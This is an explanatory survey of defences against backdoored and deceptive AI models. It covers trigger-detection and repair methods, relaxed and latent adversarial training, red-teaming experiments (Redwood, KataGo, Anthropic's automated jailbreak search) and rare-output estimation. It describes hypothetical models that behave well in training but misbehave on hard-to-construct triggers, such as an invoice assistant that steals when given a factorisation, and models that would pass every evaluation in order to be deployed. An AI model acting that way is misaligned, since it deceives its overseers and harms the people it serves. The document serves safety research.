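The obstacle is purely computational. A class of classifiers that each have an $R$-bit description has at most $2^R$ members, so its VC dimension is at most $R$. Since $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on only one of $2^n$ inputs, a defender with unlimited computation would almost always win. An efficient defender who had the original key would also win, by computing the correct bit and comparing.

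### Measuring the depth of a decision tree

A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, the defender only has to evaluate the tree once and flag the input if it ends at an unusually deep leaf. This works because a tree can single out a very small set of inputs only by checking many of their bits.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, $\varepsilon$ is below one in ten billion, and the defender flags inputs that reach a leaf at depth 17 or more. Each leaf that deep is reached by at most one in $2^{17}$ (131,072) random inputs, so fewer than 1% of random inputs reach any of them, and false alarms are rare. For the same reason, the honest tree almost always sends the random trigger to a leaf at depth 16 or less.

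Let $k$ be the depth of the trigger's leaf in the backdoored tree. Together, the two trees check at most $16+k$ bits of the trigger. Any input that agrees with the trigger on those bits reaches the same two leaves, so the trees disagree on it too. Such inputs make up at least $2^{-(16+k)}$ of all inputs, and this share can be at most $\varepsilon$. So $k$ must be at least 18, and the defender flags the trigger.

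According to Christiano and colleagues, it is unknown whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn such trees from random examples, while the depth check needs no examples. They call the check a mechanistic defence because it uses how the classifier computed its answer. They are interested in such defences because they might catch AI systems that behave well only in training.

A similar check for logical formulas would flag any input that gives some gate an unusual combination of values. Thomas Read found a formula that defeats it. With four bits, and writing "and" as multiplication and "or" as $\vee$, it is

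$$\big((x_1\vee x_4x_2)\,x_2\vee x_4x_3\big)\,x_3.$$

This equals $x_3x_4$ on every input except 1110. In the version with $n$ bits, each possible combination of input values to a gate occurs on at least an eighth of random inputs, so the trigger doesn't give any gate an unusual combination. Multiplying out the formula reveals the backdoor, because one term is then true only when the first $n-1$ bits are all 1.

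### Attackers who can only poison the training data

The result on circuits assumes the attacker can write the classifier directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples installs the rule, then training is an algorithm that learns the rule. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same algorithm and recover the rule to the same accuracy. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way.

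Kaneko tested two secret rules on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's success at reconstructing the rule rose together. When recovering the rule meant solving learning with rounding, a problem related to learning with errors, neither did better than chance.

The defender's labelled examples must include triggers, which may be hard to get. Kaneko suggests they could come from deliberate attacks on one's own model or from investigations after an incident, but a defender who has never seen a trigger has nothing to learn from. The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to the secret, or who tamper with the weights or the random numbers used in training.

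### Repairing a model with random queries

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that training a supplied network a little further can completely fail to remove a backdoor. An attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a constant-factor increase in size, so that it computes the same function but no longer responds to gradient descent. Changing any single weight in the rewritten network does not change its output, so the gradient, which measures the effect of each weight separately, is zero for every loss function. The user might notice that training changes nothing, but the backdoor would still be there.

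*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) uses a different approach, based on random self-reducibility. A function has this property if one can compute its value at any input from its values at random inputs. The method relies on the structure of the true labels and does not try to find the backdoor.

Linear functions over a finite field are the simplest example. Suppose the correct answer for a pair of numbers is $3x_1+5x_2$ modulo 17. The supplied model is wrong on two of the 289 possible inputs. One of them is $x = (4, 7)$, where the attacker has changed the output from 13 to 0. To recover the correct answer, the user picks a random pair $u$, say (9, 2), and queries the model on $u$ and $x-u$, which is (12, 5) modulo 17. The model correctly outputs 3 and 10, and because the true function is linear, their sum, 13, is the correct answer for $x$.

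Each of the two queries is uniformly random on its own, so each returns a wrong answer with probability 2/289. The sum is therefore wrong at most 1.4% of the time, and the most common result of five attempts is wrong less than once in 30,000. This holds for every input, even one chosen by an attacker who fully knows the method. To defeat the method, the attacker would have to corrupt so many answers that an ordinary accuracy test would reveal it.

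In this example, the user could also find the coefficients from two correctly labelled examples and discard the model. Repair is useful only if it is easier than learning from scratch, and sometimes it is much easier. For example, if the label is the parity of a hidden subset of the input bits and some training labels are wrong, cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can learn the rule from random examples. But someone who can query an accurate model at chosen inputs can extract the rule efficiently, even if the model's supplier is dishonest.

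### Which functions allow repair?

Over the real numbers, the trick has to be modified because $x-u$ may fall outside the range of valid inputs or in a region that the attacker has corrupted. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead pick two random points on a line through $x$, each uniformly distributed on its own. They extrapolate from the model's answers at these points to estimate the value at $x$, then take the median of many such estimates. The number of queries does not depend on the number of input variables $n$. The method also needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes about $n$ of them.

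But the method amplifies small errors by a factor on the order of $n$. To guarantee an answer within $\delta$ on every input, it needs a model that is already within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. For example, estimating a tax bill from 100 numbers to within \$100 would require a model that is usually right to within five cents. For polynomials of degree $k$, the method uses $k+1$ points on the line, and errors can grow by a factor on the order of $(nk^2)^k$, which is about 700 million for $n = 100$ and $k = 3$.

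A third class consists of functions of $n$ bits, with each bit written as +1 or −1. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the bits. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require every weight to be either zero or at least $\tau$ in size. The repair program queries the supplied model to find the parities with large weights, then discards the model and estimates the weights from fresh labelled examples. The supplier cannot hide a parity with a large weight without making the model noticeably less accurate. The supplier therefore has almost no influence over the repaired classifier, whose distribution is nearly the same for any accurate model supplied.

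Decision trees of depth up to $\log_2 n$ belong to this class with $\tau=2/n$. The repair takes polynomial time, while the standard algorithm for learning these trees from random examples takes time on the order of $n^{\log n}$. But the supplied model may err on at most a fraction $(\tau/12)^2$ of inputs, or one in 360,000 for 100-bit inputs.

The repair methods' assumptions are almost the reverse of those in Christiano and colleagues' game. In the game, the attacker chooses the distribution and the honest classifier, and the trigger is random. The repair methods assume that the attacker can choose the input but not the distribution or the true labels. They also need only to query the model, while the game's defender can read all of it.

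These techniques must assume something about the true labels. If the labels have no structure, a model's outputs on some inputs give no information about the true labels of other inputs, and querying the model is no better than collecting labelled examples. Photographs have structure, but no known identity gives the label of one photograph from the labels of random others. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work for real models.

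### Averaging over noise

Smoothing requires much less structure. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed it in 2022 for models whose output is a number between −1 and 1. The user replaces the supplied model $h$ by $\tilde h$, whose value at $x$ is the average of $h$ over copies of $x$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$ in the valid range,

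$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(x')|\ \le\ \frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-x'\|_2.$$

The inequality holds for every $h$, even one chosen maliciously, whereas Cohen and colleagues' certificate applies only if the supplied classifier gives one label to most noisy copies of the input. With $\sigma=1$, a trigger that moves the input by 0.05 can change the smoothed output by at most 0.19.

The accuracy lost to smoothing depends on the true function. If inputs are uniformly distributed over some region and the true output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, smoothing adds at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$ to the average error. Goldwasser and colleagues give an example with $L=d^{-3/4}$, an original error of $\eta$ and $\sigma=\eta\,d^{1/4}$. For $d=3072$ and $\eta=0.1$, triggers of size up to about 0.05 can change the output by at most ¼, but the error may rise from 0.1 to as much as 0.3. Real networks may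 lose less accuracy than the bound, and the user can measure the loss on test data.

The method works only if the user knows roughly how large the trigger can be. An attacker who knows $\sigma$ can plant a backdoor with a much larger trigger. An error-correcting code can keep a signature in the input readable under the noise, so the averaged model still responds to it. The user can increase $\sigma$, but enough noise to destroy a large trigger may also make the model useless on ordinary inputs.

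Smoothing also fails if the attacker targets one input and corrupts the model's answers everywhere around it, since the average of those answers is then wrong too. The corrupted region is so small that it contains almost no ordinary inputs, so overall accuracy hardly changes. Random self-reduction avoids this problem because it spreads its queries over the whole distribution.

### Extra computation after the input arrives

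*Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025) studies whether a defender gains anything by working on an input after seeing it. The attackers in the paper search for adversarial inputs and do not plant backdoors. Under several strong cryptographic assumptions, the paper constructs a task where each question has many valid answers and the defender provably gains from this extra work.

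Suppose the defender can use about $S$ steps for training. After receiving the attacker's questions, the defender can use roughly $\sqrt S$ more steps to either answer most of them correctly or detect that they are unusual, even if the attacker also has about $S$ steps. No defender with the same training limit can achieve this by publishing a fixed model that runs in far fewer than $\sqrt S$ steps, even against considerably weaker attackers.

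The result depends on the limit on the published model's running time, because otherwise the defender could include the later computation in the model. It therefore supports spending more computation on suspicious inputs than a model normally uses. However, it comes from a specially constructed task and gives no method for flagging backdoor triggers.

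## Relaxed adversarial training

A dishonest trainer inserts a backdoor deliberately, but alignment researchers worry that honest training could accidentally produce a similar model, one that behaves well on nearly every input but does serious harm on a few rare ones. Paul Christiano, who later helped devise the backdoor game with a random trigger, wrote in 2018 that such failures were hard to rule out, and that this was one of the most likely reasons aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible. He still saw several approaches to the problem, one of which became relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a class of bad inputs.

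### What counts as acceptable

Christiano wanted guarantees against malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to something harmful. Mere incompetence worried him less. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, follows him in asking for "acceptable" behaviour, a standard that has to meet two conditions:

- If a model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, its developers can be satisfied.
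- Requiring acceptable behaviour on every input does not make a hard task much harder.

For an AI assistant that pays a company's invoices, the standard "never makes a mistake" meets the first condition but not the second, because it is harder than the task itself. "Never uses the word 'banana'" meets only the second. "Never knowingly sends money to someone who isn't owed it" might meet both. An assistant can satisfy this standard even if it misreads an invoice or does nothing at all.

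Developers could simply reward acceptable behaviour in training, but the reward measures only average performance on training inputs. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on $n$ of them, and every failure rate seemed equally plausible beforehand. Hubinger calculates that the chance of at least one unacceptable action on $m$ further inputs from the same distribution is

$$\frac{m}{m+n+1}.$$

After a million training inputs, this is about 1% for 10,000 further inputs and 99% for 100 million. Whether that matters depends on the stakes, because developers can correct a minor mistake with more training. In the AXRP podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), Ziegler credits Christiano with dividing alignment into two problems: judging whether a system's outputs are good, and avoiding catastrophes.

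### Triggers that nobody can construct

The formula assumes that deployment looks just like training. A deceptive model, one that behaves well in training so that it can act differently later, would look for signs that training is over. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a factoring challenge. A model could check each input for two numbers whose product is RSA-2048 and misbehave only if it finds them. The check takes one multiplication, but an adversary cannot write such an input without factoring RSA-2048. If somebody later publishes the factors, the trigger will start to appear in deployment.

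The same trick works with any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy, as in the signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues. *low vs high stakes alignment*, a set of informal notes, uses a model that does harm when it receives a solution to a particular 3-SAT formula. Hubinger's examples include an input that contains a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2019, an adversary could not even have shown that such an input existed, because nobody knew whether the hypothesis had a proof.

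Ordinary adversarial training cannot remove these triggers because it needs an actual input to train on. Relaxed adversarial training replaces the input with a pseudo-input, a description such as "the message contains the factors of RSA-2048". It works in rounds:

1. The adversary examines the model and proposes a pseudo-input on which it thinks the model would behave unacceptably.
2. An overseer estimates how likely unacceptable behaviour would be if an input fitted the description. Nobody has to produce such an input.
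3. The training program penalises the model according to this estimate and adjusts its weights.

Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs. It must be easy for the adversary to find one on which the model misbehaves, if any exist, and it must remain easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them. These requirements tend to conflict. A very permissive definition of pseudo-inputs would let the adversary propose "an input that makes the model want to kill everyone", and any model, however good, would fail on it. A definition that allows only actual inputs reduces the method to ordinary adversarial training.

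The 3-SAT example shows how the relaxation can be stricter than necessary. The formula may have no solution, in which case the harmful branch can never run. The notes argue that an overseer may object to the branch anyway, without having to solve the formula. That seems reasonable when the model can do its job equally well without the branch.

### Hubinger's penalty and a worked case

Let $M$ be the model and $x$ an input it receives in deployment. $C(M,x)$ means that $M$ behaves unacceptably on $x$, and a pseudo-input $\alpha$ is a condition that each input either meets or fails. Hubinger starts from the approximation

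$$P\big(C(M,x)\big)\ \approx\ \max_{\alpha}\ P\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x)\big).$$

The product on the right is the probability that an input both meets the condition and leads to unacceptable behaviour. It never exceeds the left side, and the two are equal if every input that leads to unacceptable behaviour meets the condition.

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, so an overseer estimates them. In Hubinger's version, the overseer is $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$, an amplified form of the model itself. It might be a person who divides a hard question into parts and gives them to many copies of $M$. If $P_M$ stands for the overseer's estimates and $\mathrm{Adv}(M)$ for the pseudo-input that the adversary proposes, the penalty is

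$$L_M=P_M\big(\alpha(x)\big)\cdot P_M\big(C(M,x)\mid\alpha(x)\big),\qquad \alpha=\mathrm{Adv}(M).$$

An earlier version of the penalty depended only on whether the model was unacceptable on the proposed pseudo-input. Weighting by probability makes it less important to restrict the descriptions, because a far-fetched description gets a low $P_M(\alpha(x))$. The weighting helps less if someone in deployment is trying to make the model fail, because a description like "a message designed to make this assistant steal" is then quite likely.

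Suppose the invoice assistant pays correctly unless a message contains the factors of a fixed number $N$, in which case it sends all the money to a stranger. If $N$ were 8,051, an ordinary adversary would soon find the factors 83 and 97, write the message and train on it. If $N$ has 617 digits, the adversary can't find the factors. A relaxed adversary can still propose the condition "the message contains the factors of $N$". The overseer estimates that the probability of such a message is one in a million. It has also found the relevant branch inside the model, so it puts the probability of theft given such a message at 99%. The penalty is the product of the two probabilities, $9.9\times10^{-7}$.

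The adversary could instead have proposed "the message comes from a new supplier", which describes 5% of messages. If the overseer thinks the assistant would steal on one in a million of those, the penalty is $5\times10^{-8}$, about a twentieth of the penalty for the factors, so the factors are the better proposal. Once training has removed the branch, the assistant is no more likely to steal on messages with the factors than on others. The penalty for that pseudo-input then falls to $10^{-12}$, and the adversary has to propose a different one.

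The penalty depends on the 99% estimate. An overseer who saw only the assistant's behaviour would see nothing harmful and have no reason to think that the factors of $N$ made any difference. It would therefore estimate a probability of one in a million for these messages too, and training would barely penalise the harmful branch.

The formula does not strictly need an adversary, since "any input at all" is also a valid pseudo-input and makes the approximation exact. But the overseer then has to find the problem without help. According to Hubinger, a separate adversary gives the overseer a specific description, which is easier to check, and developers can train the adversary directly by rewarding it for proposals the overseer finds alarming.

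### What the overseer has to know

The penalty guarantees acceptable behaviour only if the overseer's low estimates are right. For every bad model, the adversary must be able to find a pseudo-input that convinces the overseer of the danger. Training must also be able to find a good model that the overseer can confidently approve.

Hubinger considers this last requirement the most critical. An overseer can partly satisfy the others by refusing to approve anything it doesn't understand, since it need not prove that a model is bad. But an overseer that understands no capable model would reject them all. Verification programs have a similar problem when they cannot certify a network that is in fact robust. The overseer therefore has to know more about the model than the model knows about itself, at least on questions that affect whether the model is acceptable.

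Using the model to oversee itself is also risky, because an amplified version of a bad model may also be bad. Hubinger suggests having an older, trusted version check the new one. If oversight begins to fail once the new version is 1,000 training steps ahead, the old version could check it after 999 steps. If the old version finds a problem, it can find the first bad version in about ten checks by halving the range each time, and training can restart from just before that point. This search assumes that a problem stays visible once it appears.

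Christiano argued that the overseer's task might be feasible because gradient descent builds complicated abilities only if they affect performance in training. A malign failure needs such abilities, so the parts of the network that would carry it out must already be active on training data, even if they do something harmless there. In the invoice example, the assistant transfers money every day, and only the condition for stealing is unusual. An overseer could therefore study this activity and ask what would redirect it. The argument doesn't cover a backdoor that a dishonest trainer writes into the weights by hand.

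It also doesn't cover a model whose bad behaviour depends on something it hasn't inferred yet. An assistant might pay honestly only because it has never inferred that nobody audits one of the accounts. The overseer then has no finished branch to find. The overseer has to predict what the assistant would do after learning more or thinking for longer, which may be as hard as building the ordinary input would have been.

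Penalising the misbehaviour an overseer can see may also teach a model to misbehave in ways the overseer cannot see. Christiano acknowledged that many rounds of selection might remove only the comprehensible failures. He thought that if transparency tools revealed a potential catastrophe and developers had any doubts about their methods, they should treat it as a near miss and rework the project. Hubinger answered that the penalty only has to work before a model becomes deceptive. Until then, training may overfit to the overseer's signal, but the model is not trying to fool anyone. This argument depends on the penalty taking effect before deception begins, which someone still has to establish.

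### Transparency tools in December 2026

Current tools do not give an overseer the knowledge that this proposal needs. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully explain how neural networks work, which has proved difficult. The team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning.

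One motive is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have been more successful. Anthropic uses monitors based on them in production, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

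*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which consists of two language models. The first turns an activation (a list of numbers from inside the network being studied) into a written description. The second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training them together rewards descriptions that preserve the information in the activation, so people don't have to supply correct explanations.

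This could help an overseer understand what a model is doing with the message it is processing, but relaxed adversarial training concerns messages that nobody has seen. The invoice assistant's check for the factors of $N$ gives the same negative result on every ordinary message, so a description of the activations might not mention it.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team reported a similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

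Cammarata is more optimistic, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. He attributes much of the earlier confusion to faults in an old image network, InceptionV1, whose last layer seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Later improvements in network design made 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data.

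Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. If it holds for the largest language models, Hubinger's hardest requirement looks much easier to meet. But understanding most neurons still falls short of confidently ruling out a rare behaviour, which may depend on the neurons not yet understood or on how several understood ones interact.

### The Redwood experiment

The best-known early experiment on catastrophic failures in text used ordinary adversarial training, with people as the adversaries. Redwood Research, a nonprofit alignment lab, ran it at Christiano's suggestion. The results are from 2022, and the models were tiny by current standards.

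In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had one language model continue stories by a sentence and trained a second, with 304 million parameters, to block any continuation in which a character was injured. They counted any injury the second model let through as a catastrophe. Attackers could write any story they liked, so they were not limited to small changes within a perturbation radius.

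The baseline classifier learned from 166,210 labelled passages, mostly from fan fiction. The team then added examples from three kinds of attack, replacing an equal number of ordinary passages each time so that the total stayed the same:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, trying to describe injuries that the classifier would miss.
- GPT-3 paraphrased successful attacks, which gave 12,514 more.
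- Contractors produced another 4,904 with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score.

Training on all three roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes for the baseline classifier to 44 minutes for the final one. With the tool, it rose from 13 to 26 minutes.

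The team could also make the filter strict enough to block every continuation with an injury score above about 0.002, which meant rejecting around a quarter of random passages. Human judges still rated the remaining continuations about as highly as unfiltered ones. This fits the second condition for acceptability, at least for a task where the generator can try again.

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary passages. Each of the four classifiers missed two or three of the 2,447 injurious passages in the test set. Two misses are consistent with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so even a test set of 100,000 passages couldn't show which classifier was safest.

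The remaining failures were milder on average. The worst of ten sampled attacks on the baseline classifier mentioned the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst of ten on the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But Ziegler and colleagues report that members of the research team found more serious failures, including direct injuries, when they used the tool themselves. The contractors' results therefore understated what a determined attacker could do.

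The experiment mainly measured resistance to familiar kinds of attack. The attackers did search for new failures in the final classifier, which is a step towards a worst-case test, but the classifier had already been trained on earlier results from the tool they used. They still succeeded in under half an hour. Redwood later added a note to its announcement, reproduced by BlueDot Narrated, saying that the tone had been "overly positive" given "somewhat weak results".

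### Attacking activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training comes closer to Christiano's idea, because the attacker does not need an input that causes the failure. It changes the activations inside the network instead. If $h_\theta$ computes the activations at some layer and $g_\theta$ does the rest of the work, training looks for

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}L\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(X)+z),\,Y\big)\Big].$$

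Suppose the invoice assistant has an internal value that is 1 if a message contains the factors of $N$ and 0 otherwise, and the assistant steals if this value exceeds ½. No feasible search will find a message that sets the value to 1, but an attacker that can change the network's activations can add 1 to it directly. Training then weakens the connection between the value and the theft. The altered activation is called a pseudo-input because it stands for whatever message would have produced it.

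An attack on activations may fail if it changes a layer before the check, because it still has to find numbers that pass the check, which may be as hard as factoring $N$. It may also miss the real trigger if the trigger changes the activations by more than $\varepsilon$. Some altered activations can't be produced by any message, and training the model to resist them may reduce accuracy with no benefit. As with input attacks, gradient steps may miss the worst change.

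In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the method on image and text models and found that it usually improved robustness to attacks not used in training, compared with ordinary adversarial training. Later that year, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues trained language models with a targeted version, in which the attacker steers the model towards specified harmful answers. This made the models more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals, and helped remove planted backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

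Relaxed adversarial training aims for results like removing a backdoor without its trigger. However, the experimenters had planted the backdoors themselves, so they knew what to look for and which harmful behaviour to target. Their tests measure resistance to a selection of attacks and backdoors, some of them new to the model, but do not establish its worst-case behaviour.

### Attackers that adapt to the defence

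A stricter test is to train a new attacker against each defended system. Tom Tseng and colleagues did this in 2024 with KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. Earlier work had shown that an otherwise weak opponent could beat it by getting it to misjudge groups of stones arranged in a loop. They tried three defences: training on such positions, repeating rounds of attack and defence, and changing the network design. Some worked against the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three, often with variations on the same loop.

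Here the attacker could make any legal move and adapt to the program it faced, so the experiment tested worst-case behaviour much more directly than a fixed set of attacks does. The program's losses prove that the defence was not robust, but winning every game would have shown only that this attacker found no weakness. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, had already cited attacks on superhuman game programs as evidence that more capable systems might not be more robust.

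Developers now also automate the search for attacks on deployed language models. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company built such a system to test the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From April to September 2026, Anthropic compared the system's findings with those from its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for successful jailbreaks. In October, it recorded that it had met its goal of matching or exceeding the combined abilities of the hundreds of bug bounty participants.

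That is a far stronger attacker than Redwood's contractors with their rewriting tool, and a useful measure of how hard the classifiers are to break. But it only compares two groups of attacks that someone found. Both the automated system and the bounty hunters have to write a prompt that works, so neither could expose a model that misbehaves only when given the factors of RSA-2048.

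## Do the impossibility results apply to trained AI systems?

Most of the theorems concern small changes to an input and count every wrong label as an error. Alignment researchers can tolerate ordinary mistakes, but they need a guarantee that no input at all will lead the system to cause a catastrophe. This goal allows the system more errors and gives the attacker more freedom, so only some of the proofs carry over to it.

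### If only catastrophes count

If refusing is harmless, a system that refuses every request causes no catastrophe on any input, so no theorem can rule out safe systems altogether. A theorem could still show that a safe system can't be useful, or that nobody can find or recognise one that is.

The geometric theorems that cover even perfect classifiers do not apply here, because Fawzi and colleagues and Shafahi and colleagues assume that no label, or at least not the label under attack, covers more than half of the input space, while "safe" should cover nearly all of it. Theorems that assume the classifier already makes some errors still apply. If one in $10^{20}$ Gaussian inputs in 3,072 dimensions caused a catastrophe, half of all inputs would lie within a distance of 9.3 from such an input, about a sixth of their typical length. But these theorems give no such bound if no input causes a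 catastrophe, and the prompts people write do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

The trade-off between robustness and accuracy still partly holds. Suppose the task in Tsipras and colleagues' paper is to label payments "genuine" or "fraudulent", and the only catastrophe is approving a fraudulent one. The attack makes all the weak features of a fraudulent payment look genuine, and in 5% of cases the strong feature looks genuine too. These payments look exactly like the 95% of genuine ones whose strong feature is right. A system that approves 95% of genuine payments must therefore approve at least 5% of fraudulent ones. To approve only 0.1% of fraudulent payments, it could approve at most 1.9% of genuine ones. The standard "never knowingly pays someone who isn't owed money" does not create this trade-off, because approving a perfect forgery does not violate it.

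Similarly, in the hard learning tasks, a system can always stay safe by refusing to answer, but it needs to know the hidden rule to be useful as well.

Results about checking a supplied model carry over almost unchanged. In the ReLU network that encodes a 3-SAT formula, the attacker can already choose any point in the input range, and the answer "stop" could represent any catastrophic action. Deciding whether some input triggers that action is therefore NP-hard in the worst case. The signature backdoor also doesn't depend on the input changes being small. Its proof assumes only that nobody can forge signatures, so the signed message could request something catastrophic. For alignment, results about checking a model matter more than those about whether robust classifiers exist.

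### Training is not an attacker

In these proofs, someone deliberately makes the backdoored models hard to check. Gradient descent might produce similar models by accident. Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) studied backdoors as an analogy for this danger. The honest classifier in their game stands for a fully cooperative model, and the backdoored one for a deceptive model. The input distribution represents the training data, and the trigger represents an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating. Flagging inputs one at a time suits this case because developers can run a monitor alongside a deployed model.

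The analogy is flawed, as they acknowledge, because the trigger in the game is random and the defences rely on that, whereas whatever sets off a deceptive model depends on its architecture and training data. It might, for example, be a date later than any in the training data. Relearning the classifier and taking a vote may also fail. If ordinary training produced the deception, the relearned copies may be deceptive too, and the vote would then confirm the bad answer.

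Christiano and colleagues have more hope for mechanistic defences, such as the depth check for decision trees. A deceptive model needs an internal process for detecting whether it is in training. A method that could identify this process should work however the process arose. Few mechanistic defences exist so far, and none for large networks.

Their proof that no efficient defence exists for general circuits requires an attacker who scrambles the program with indistinguishability obfuscation. They think ordinary training is unlikely to do that, but find it much more plausible that a trained network is obfuscated in a looser sense. However, developers can observe the whole training process, and records of it might help them as the original key would help the defender in that proof, though nobody has proved that such records would be enough.

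The current plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) depends on the impossibility results. Michael Winer explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that analysing a network's finished weights would be hopeless if someone had obfuscated them well. ARC therefore wants to record new structure in the network as training adds it, which an outside auditor with only the finished weights could not do.

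Training can also unintentionally favour models that pass checks. Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that a model whose goal was to be deployed as widely as possible would look aligned in every evaluation. If training happened to push a capable model towards such a goal, training would then reinforce the change. There is a simple precedent in image classification. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2017 finding by Papernot and colleagues that adversarial training can produce networks that defeat the usual gradient attacks but keep the underlying weakness, since they still fail on adversarial examples made for another network.

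### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Developers might settle for knowing how likely a catastrophe is, but they cannot learn this from random sampling if the probability is very small. Suppose a model produces some output on one in a billion inputs. A system that answers a billion messages a day would produce that output about once a day. But the chance of seeing it at least once in 65,536 random inputs is about 0.007%, so the estimated probability would almost always be zero, just as it would if the true probability were one in $10^{20}$.

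Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways around this. Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution $q$, under which the output is common, and corrects for the change. If $p$ is the original distribution, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right],$$

where $M(x)$ is the model's output, $t$ is the output of interest, and $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the two match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the output appears only when the first three words are a particular combination, and each of these words has a probability of 1/1000 in its position. The true probability is one in a billion. If $q$ raises each word's probability to ½, one sample in eight produces the output. Each of these hits counts as $8\times10^{-9}$, so the average is $10^{-9}$, and a thousand samples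 give a good estimate.

The method has to find inputs that produce the output, which may be infeasible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function with a 256-bit output. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the outputs as random gives that output a probability of $2^{-256}$ without a search.

Activation extrapolation doesn't need such inputs. Wu and Hilton's main version runs the model on $n$ random inputs and records the activations just before the model scores each possible next token (a word or part of a word). It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part to make $n^2$ artificial activations. The estimate is the share of these activations that would produce the output.

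Suppose the output requires two parts to both be unusually large, and each part is that large on one input in 30,000. Among 65,536 inputs, about two have a large first part and two others have a large second part, but probably none has both. Among the 4.3 billion ways to pair a first part with a second part, however, four or five have both large, which gives an estimate of about one in a billion. This estimate is right only if the two parts are independent. It can be wrong even if they are uncorrelated, because they could still tend to be large together, or never be large together.

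Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers and on eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters and sequences of English words. They first ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to measure the true probabilities, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. (The rarest tokens appeared only about four times in the 4.3 billion runs, so even their "true" probabilities are uncertain by about half.)

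Importance sampling did best, followed by activation extrapolation. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores was barely better than always guessing the same number. The version of importance sampling that adjusted each token separately did better on the smaller models, while the version that accounted for how tokens interact did better on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton suggest that larger models respond more to combinations of tokens.

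Many of the estimates were zero, which their scoring rule could not handle, so they rescaled each method's estimates using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know these probabilities in practice. They propose a scoring rule that stays finite at zero, and a new estimator that splits a rare event into more common steps. For example, an event with probability $10^{-9}$ can be split into nine steps, each with probability 1/10. At each step, the estimator keeps the activations closest to producing the output, copies them and varies the copies slightly.

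The new estimator beat the best earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied on the two-layer model when overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally. Wu and Hilton's activation extrapolation tends to overestimate the probabilities of rare events, so it could do better when underestimates are penalized much more heavily, which makes more sense if the event is a catastrophe. The new estimator can also be biased, because it samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, and that distribution may differ from the real one.

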